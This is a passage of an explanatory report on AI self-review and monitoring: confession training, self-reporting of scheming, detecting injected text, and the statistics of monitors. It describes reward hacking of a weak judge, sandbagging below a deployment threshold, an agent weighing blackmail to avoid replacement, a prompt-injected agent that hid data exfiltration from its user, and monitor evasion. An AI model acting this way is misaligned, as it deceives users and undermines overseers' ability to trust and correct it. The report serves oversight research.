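ChatGPT's denials and confessions in those conversations tended to match what the user already believed. Researchers have tried to make such reports more reliable by training models to describe their own conduct honestly. The training often works, but most of it teaches a model to admit that it did something wrong, which is a different skill from noticing that somebody led it to do so.

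### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. It works like this:

1. The model answers the user, and training rewards the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
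3. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It then judges whether the answer met each of them and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, based on how complete and accurate it is. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

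The reward model can make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it too, but Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of succeeding, but an honest confession can point to the trick in the code, which is easy to check. If the reward model accepts the honest confession more than half the time, training favours honesty.

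OpenAI tested this idea with a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge accepted more wrong answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but they grew more accurate until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

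### How often confessions are wrong

OpenAI reports a false-negative probability of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct. This is the share of all test runs in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess, so the share of misconduct that it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the runs, and about 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

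*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the paper by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination (stating invented facts).

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the remaining 4.7%. By these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but also confessed in about 21% of the runs without one. False confessions would matter more in ordinary use, where hallucinations are presumably rarer than in tests meant to provoke them. If one answer in ten contained a hallucination and both rates stayed the same, only about a third of the confessions would be true.

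Results also varied between tests. The model confessed to at least half of its misconduct in 11 of 12 evaluations, which included jailbreaks and an impossible programming task. Half is a low threshold for an auditor who wants to rely on the model's denials.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly right both before and after. When it had misbehaved, its reports after training more often stated plainly that it had failed an objective and less often expressed uncertainty. The training may have made the model more thorough rather than more honest, since a report of uncertainty isn't necessarily dishonest.

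OpenAI says almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is good news about the model's honesty, but it doesn't help an auditor find those mistakes. If the camping shop's chatbot misread sixty tents as six, it would honestly report that its claim about scarcity was true.

A confession also covers only the model's last answer. To review a 200-message conversation, a developer would need a confession after every reply, and each would compare only that reply with the instructions. In the crossword conversation, the escalation might then appear only as small doubts about whether confirming a letter counts as a hint. An auditor could collect those doubts and look for a trend.

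Barak and colleagues don't yet know whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. It might, because it can draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer. But self-attribution bias could make it more lenient.

### Flagging misconduct as it happens

An agent can also report misconduct while it is happening. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, gave agents a tool called `report_scheming` and trained them to use it whenever they covertly misbehaved. The researchers first instructed agents in 45 artificial environments to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. A labeller who knew about the side task then inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each action that served it. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on about 400 pairs of contrasting sessions.

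Lee and colleagues wanted the report to follow naturally from misconduct, so that it would be hard for the model to do one without the other. The training doesn't try to make the model honest or change its goals.

They tested the agents in 15 unfamiliar environments, including programming, computer administration and simulated office work. The median session had 39 to 51 tool calls, about twice as many as in training, and some sessions had more than 100. The table shows how often an agent completed its side task undetected.

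| Agent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

Assuming the agents completed their side tasks as often as before, they reported about 89%, 58% and 78% of the completed tasks, respectively. They raised almost no false alarms in harmless sessions.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a separate monitor. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. Neither letting the monitor see the agent's private reasoning nor training it on the same sessions closed the gap. The agents' reports had the greatest advantage when each action looked normal by itself, such as booking a needlessly expensive flight. The monitor did as well or better when a single action was plainly suspicious, such as downloading malware. Using both the reports and the monitor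 gave the best protection when the researchers tried to defeat them.

These reports could avoid some of the problems with long transcripts. A reviewer can search for them instead of reading 800,000 tokens, and software can store them outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove them. The flight example resembles gradual manipulation because the evidence is spread over actions that look harmless. But the agent knew about its side task from its instructions, while a chatbot that a player leads along one letter at a time has no such instruction to recognise.

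The training carried over to misconduct that nobody had requested. In one test, an agent managed a company's emails with the general goal of serving American interests and discovered that an executive planned to replace it. It could blackmail him or leak confidential information. Undetected misconduct became less common as the number of training pairs rose from 42 to 395. But here too, the agent itself had chosen the misconduct.

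Training a model to report on itself can change how it behaves the rest of the time. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the main model works. The paper also describes an earlier method in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives.

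### Predicting one's own failures

A model might also help an auditor by predicting where it will go wrong. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, and checked these predictions by running both versions of the prompt.

In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a maths problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini did so in all 10. But when the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether the addition would change its answer, both models said no. This is only one example, but it is a reason to be cautious if the agent in the bakery case says the hidden text did not affect its ranking.

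Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models on questions of this kind. All three improved, but they may have learned how language models generally behave rather than how to examine themselves. In one comparison, Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

To find out whether self-reports help auditors, the researchers gave a model a description of a scenario and asked what it would be unsure about, what it might miss (including the manipulation that would be hardest for it to detect), and what combination of pressures would make it do something it shouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the answers, then spent up to ten turns trying to provoke unsafe behaviour from the model, which had no memory of the questions. A separate judge scored the model's behaviour without seeing its predictions.

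Before training, at least one predicted failure occurred in 52% to 56% of the scored cases for the three open models. These figures probably overstate how accurate the predictions were, because the auditor usually designed its tests around them. A model that predicts it will give in to a tight deadline is more likely to be right if the auditor then includes one in the test. The figures also exclude failures that the model didn't predict.

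The auditor found slightly more bad behaviour in Llama and Qwen when it had their self-reports, and training increased the difference, but the effects were so small that Zeng and colleagues don't claim a clear benefit. The third model, GPT-OSS-20B, behaved worse on average after the training, even when the auditor had no self-report.

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve the instructions for models that graded text. It made more progress using the grades and example outputs than using untrained models' explanations, which named conflicts in the instructions that hadn't affected the models' decisions. After each open model was trained with the method that worked best for it, the explanations became more useful than the grades and outputs alone. An auditor who gets an explanation from an untrained model should therefore check it against what the model did.

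### Admitting misconduct and noticing manipulation

A model can know that it broke a rule without knowing that somebody steered it into doing so.

| Case | Admitting misconduct | Noticing manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Crossword | The chatbot gave answers although its instructions allowed only hints | The player got them through a series of slightly bolder requests |
| Bakery | The agent ranked the most expensive bakery first without a good reason | Hidden text on the bakery's page told it to |

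In the crossword case, the chatbot might admit that it gave away too much but blame its own carelessness. A developer could learn from this whether the chatbot follows its instructions, but not whether players are manipulating it.

A manipulated model may also believe that it did nothing wrong. Suppose the crossword player falsely says she is testing the app for its maker and has permission to see the answers. If the chatbot believes her, its confession could list the rule against giving answers, say that she was exempt and conclude that the chatbot complied. If the reward model also accepted her claim, training would reward this sincere but mistaken confession.

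Some results suggest this is a real limitation. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Its confessions did worse on this test after training, mostly because of borderline cases in which it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that had to work out whether something such as a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's reasoning. This didn't surprise the researchers, because confessions are about wrongdoing and most of these tests didn't involve any.

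The agents trained by Lee and colleagues had a similar weakness. They reported their side task less often when the instructions presented it as legitimate, routine work, so their reports depended partly on whether the task looked like misconduct.

### Can a model notice that it was steered?

A fairly direct test of the bakery case is to hijack an agent through hidden instructions and see whether it tells the user. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers don't usually report whether the agent does. Only one of the paper's attacks on leading models succeeded. In that case, the agent sent out the data the attacker wanted, then told the user only that the legitimate task had succeeded. One case can't show how often this happens, and we can't tell from the agent's silence whether it had noticed the attack.

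In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect text that someone else has inserted into their output. They gave models harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept those on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply, and later asked it whether any of its messages contained inserted text.

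Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never denied writing text that was its own. More explicit prompting raised its detection of altered reasoning to 95%. It also often returned to its original preference without recognising the interference, including in 28% of cases with a fake earlier reply. The crossword chatbot might likewise stop giving away letters without reporting that anyone had pushed it to give them away.

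Models recognised inserted text mainly by its mismatched writing style. That clue is missing when a user persuades a model, because the model writes the replies itself. Models can also be wrong about what they wrote. In a test on coding sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

Other researchers have altered models' internal activity directly. In an earlier experiment cited by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 could identify a concept planted this way about 20% of the time. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to detect such changes. As a side effect, one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to complying with 23%, even when nobody was altering its activity. The training had probably weakened the effects of its earlier safety training.

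Huang and colleagues trained a second model to describe Llama's internal activity, and it usually revealed the secret hint that Llama tended to leave out. The second model may simply have detected the hint's wording, which described it as a top-secret shortcut, and manipulative messages rarely include such a clear label.

A method that Zeng and colleagues used on multi-turn conversations may be the closest to the training an audit needs. They changed something partway through a conversation, had the model continue from there and scored its behaviour. They then trained models to predict that score. This teaches a model how an earlier change can affect its later behaviour, but it doesn't require the model to find the manipulative message in a finished transcript. The training improved two of the three models on the main benchmark and made the third worse.

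Researchers could adapt this method to train models to notice manipulation. They could run a conversation with and without a player's false claim to be a tester and, if the chatbot's behaviour changes, reward it for identifying the claim. They would also need conversations in which the player really was a tester, or the chatbot might learn to report manipulation whenever something a player said changed its behaviour.

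## When a self-review can serve as an oversight signal

Even a model trained to notice manipulation will sometimes be wrong, and how much its mistakes matter depends on how people use its verdict. A developer might use a self-review to find transcripts for a person to read, to block an action, or to certify that nothing went wrong.

### Finding, blocking and certifying

If a person reads every flagged transcript, a false alarm only takes up reading time. A miss leaves the developer no worse off than having no review, as long as nobody assumes unflagged transcripts are harmless. If the staff can read 50 transcripts a week, the reviewer only has to rank transcripts well enough that the top 50 contain far more manipulation than a random 50 would, so it doesn't need a well-chosen threshold for flagging.

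False alarms do more harm when software acts on the verdict without a person checking it. If the camping shop's system ends a chat whenever a reviewer flags manipulation, each false alarm cuts off an innocent customer. A miss may do less harm because the reviewer can check again at the next turn, but that check comes too late if an agent has already made an irreversible payment.

The rule for combining repeated verdicts matters a great deal. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), Claude wrote 30 dialogues of 20 messages each, and in ten of them the user formed a one-sided attachment to a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.1 then checked for such an attachment five times after every message. Blocking a dialogue only when all five verdicts were positive caught all ten attachments and stopped none of the other 20 dialogues. Blocking on a majority stopped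 six of those 20, and blocking on any single positive verdict stopped 12. Most of the false alarms were dialogues in which the chatbot merely flattered the user.

Zero false alarms in 20 dialogues is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 14%. The attachments may also have been unusually plain, because one Claude model wrote the dialogues and another judged them.

Certifying a transcript as clean is the most demanding use of a self-review. Nobody looks at the transcript again, so whenever the review misses manipulation, it gives false assurance. The next calculation shows that a clean verdict also changes the odds of manipulation less than a flag does.

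### When manipulation is rare

Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks in Hu and colleagues' short conversations and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. Suppose a reviewer did equally well at detecting manipulation. If *p* is the share of transcripts that are manipulated, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With 1 manipulated transcript in 1,000, this is 0.000783 / (0.000783 + 0.057942), or 1.3%. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 transcripts at that rate and at 1 in 10.

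| | 1 in 1,000 manipulated | 1 in 10 manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated transcripts flagged | 78 | 7,830 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 5,794 | 5,220 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 1 in 75 | 6 in 10 |
| Manipulated transcripts missed | 22 | 2,170 |
| Unflagged transcripts that are manipulated | about 1 in 4,300 | about 1 in 40 |

At the lower rate, a team reading 50 flagged transcripts a week would need more than two years to read them all. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the reviewer caught all 100 manipulated transcripts, only 1.7% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten, at the current recall, would raise that share to about 12%.

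The flags still help find manipulated transcripts, because a flagged transcript is about 13 times as likely to be manipulated as one picked at random. They would be a poor basis for blocking, since 74 of every 75 blocks would be mistakes.

A clean verdict is harder to interpret because its apparent accuracy comes almost entirely from the rarity of manipulation. When 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains manipulation, an unflagged transcript has a 99.98% chance of being harmless, but it had a 99.9% chance before the review. A flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by 13.5 (0.783 / 0.058), while a clean verdict divides them by only 4.3 (0.942 / 0.217).

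People who ask for a review often have a reason to be suspicious, so the chance that their transcript contains manipulation may be closer to 1 in 10. At that rate, a flag is worth acting on, but a clean verdict still leaves a 2.5% chance of manipulation. The calculation assumes that recall stays at 78.3%, but recall can be much lower in long transcripts.

### Adding a second reviewer

A developer could try to catch more manipulation by using two reviewers and accepting a flag from either. If both have the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.217 × 0.217 = 4.7% of manipulated transcripts. The false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.942² = 11.3%, because either reviewer can wrongly flag a harmless transcript. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is manipulated, about 1 flag in 120 would be correct.

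Requiring both reviewers to flag a transcript lowers recall to 61%, but it suits blocking better because the false-positive rate drops to 0.3% and about 15% of flags are correct.

All of this depends on the two reviewers making independent errors. If they fail on the same transcripts, the second reviewer adds cost but the miss rate stays at 21.7%, and two clean verdicts are no stronger evidence than one.

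Copies of one model are not independent reviewers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to difficult four-option science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Running the same review several times can reveal that a model is unsure, but not a mistake it makes every time.

Hiding who wrote the text doesn't solve this problem either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than their general leniency would predict.

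A different model can find some of the errors that the original misses. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Together, two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. When the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them.

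That mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus 4.6. Jha (2026) likewise found in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that pairs of equally skilled monitors from different model families detected sabotaged code no better than pairs from the same family.

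Models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Using the two best models may therefore provide less independence than using two mediocre ones, though mediocre models miss more.

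Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of those items may have had debatable labels, since the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose. But Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

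*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten judges worth about 3.5 even when they are unanimous.

If the two reviewers' errors in the calculation were as correlated as Kohli found, both would miss 0.217² + (0.391 × 0.217 × 0.783), or 11.4% of manipulated transcripts. That is more than twice the 4.7% they would both miss if their errors were independent, but about half the 21.7% that one reviewer would miss alone, so a second model would still be worth having. The 11.4% figure is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from a task with pairs of sentences.

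Developers may be able to choose a second model whose failures overlap less with the first model's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a compression program to measure how much structure the writing of 38 models had in common. The pairs that differed most had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the pairs that differed least. Similarity in meaning didn't predict shared failure in this way.

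None of these experiments used long conversations, where reviewers can also miss something because of where it appears in the transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed sharply in Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's position tests, so a pair like this might share fewer misses than two models that are weak at the same positions, but nobody has tested this on manipulation.

### How test sets flatter a detector

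Research on hijacked agents, like the one in the bakery case, shows how test results can mislead a developer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then tested several detectors themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. About half the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of its flags were correct. That share would fall to 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and to 0.4% if 0.1% were.

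The detector's precision also depends on the harmless sessions in the test. Some were "hard negatives", legitimate sessions that resemble attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, the detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% against hard negatives alone.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompt for checking whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on the AgentDojo benchmark but 31.3% on AgentDrift. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, 32% of its flags would be correct on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. A developer who had seen only the AgentDojo result would therefore overestimate its precision on sessions like AgentDrift's about sixfold.

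Even worse, detectors trained on a benchmark can learn quirks of its data. One that counted words and phrases had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but only 0.520 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing. One quirk it had learned was the number "2026", which appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones.

To build the *AgentDrift* benchmark, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B generate 12,536 agent sessions from instructions that fixed the label of every step. When the same model reviewed the sessions to check those labels, it wrongly rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, treating legitimate content as malicious. In one hard negative, for example, an email thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address at the user's own company.

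A manual audit of 1,200 sessions, including 200 hard negatives, found that 99.6% had entirely correct labels. If Pinjari and Saint-Germain had used the model's verdicts as ground truth, a good detector would have appeared to miss almost 1,500 attacks. The auditors had an easier task because they were checking existing labels rather than labelling from scratch, but the gap between their findings and the model's verdicts is far too large to be explained by that.

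This result also complicates the evidence on self-review, because the model was judging its own text and its main error on the hard negatives was still being too suspicious. Any leniency it may have had toward its own text didn't prevent false alarms.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use model reviews to find transcripts for people to read. A summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report by the website ai.rud.is (2026) gives the following coverage of the company's internal traffic.

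| Traffic | Reviewer | Reviewer reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | Input and output | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | Input and output | 0.2% |
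| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. According to the website, the monitoring doesn't cover all agent use, and there are simple ways to disable it.

This is close to fresh-context self-review, since Claude models are reading the work of Claude agents, and it carries the same risk of shared errors. The reviewer that reads only outputs would also have trouble detecting manipulation by a user. In the crossword conversation, it would see the chatbot confirming letters but not the user's requests that led the chatbot to confirm them.

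OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool results. According to IT Brief UK, it has covered tens of millions of agent sessions and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity. Less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions led to an alert, so serious misconduct may be rare enough that most alerts are false alarms, though the alert count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

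Both systems look for misbehaving agents inside the companies. A developer checking whether a chatbot manipulates customers would need different instructions and a separate test.

The companies have also used models to search old transcripts, and a search by Anthropic shows how a clean result can be misleading. Anthropic was looking for cybersecurity incidents in evaluations where Claude had internet access, but the search left out a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This wider search found all four incidents again. Claude had not been given the missing transcripts in the first search, so the omission did not reflect how well it judged transcripts.

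The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the other case. A setting meant for internal use stopped a safety filter from blocking contractors' chats and from recording what it flagged, so an empty list of flags looked the same as a clean record. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the contractors' messages to find out what the filter would have caught. A clean report is therefore worth little without a count of the transcripts the reviewer received, ideally with a few planted cases to confirm that flags reach the report.

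### A sound test of self-review

None of the experiments described so far tests a model on very long conversations that it took part in, with manipulation spread over many turns. A developer could build such a test from the model's own sessions.

A person or another model would play the user and follow a plan, such as getting crossword answers one letter at a time. The model under test has to write its own replies, because a model can appear impartial when reviewing other models' text and still be lenient toward its own. The developer should keep both the sessions where it resists and those where it gives way, and score them separately so that nobody confuses failed manipulation attempts with successful ones.

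The sessions should be as long as those the developer expects in practice, perhaps 20,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens. In some, the whole escalation would happen within forty messages, with other chat before and after. In others, it would build slowly across the session. Comparing the two kinds of session would show whether the reviewer has trouble with length itself or with connecting distant messages.

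Each manipulated session needs a harmless counterpart with the same topic, length and number of turns. In one counterpart, the player might ask for as many hints without getting any letters, and in another, the player might really have permission to see the answers. Matching prevents a reviewer from scoring well by relying on an irrelevant difference, as Ozmen and Majumdar's first detector did with length. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend running a simple word-based detector on the same data. If it does well, the test is probably easier than it looks.

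The developer can measure recall and the false-positive rate separately, then calculate precision for any rate of manipulation, so the test doesn't need 999 harmless sessions for each manipulated one. When Abbasi and colleagues instead discarded attacks until they were rare, the uncertainty in one of their results was about 2.5 times as large.

Testing a self-review requires many harmless sessions. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is manipulated and recall is 78.3%, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.078% for half the flags to be right. To show this with 95% confidence, the reviewer would have to review about 3,800 harmless sessions without a false alarm. The developer should measure separate false-positive rates for ordinary sessions and for harmless ones that closely resemble manipulation, and should choose the threshold on transcripts that aren't in the test.

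People have to provide the labels. At Anthropic's current ratio of tokens to words, 800,000 tokens is about 444,000 words, which takes about 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Planting the manipulation makes this manageable, because labellers can focus on the planted messages and the replies to them, then read a sample of the rest. At least two people should work independently, using the developer's instructions and any outside evidence, such as the stock list. They should record which messages matter, so the developer can check whether the reviewer flagged the session for the right reason.

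The developer can then request a review of every session in several ways: in the next message of the original conversation, in a new session, after compaction, and from a different model. If a new session catches manipulation that the original conversation misses, the layout or the influence of the earlier messages probably caused the miss. If only the different model catches it, the original model may lack the necessary knowledge. The question should have the same neutral wording in every review.

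Anyone who wants to certify transcripts also needs to test the reviewer against people trying to get past it. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced a detector's recall from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent, and a language model may be harder to fool than that simple detector. A manipulator who can see the verdicts and try again would be a better test than a fixed set of attacks.
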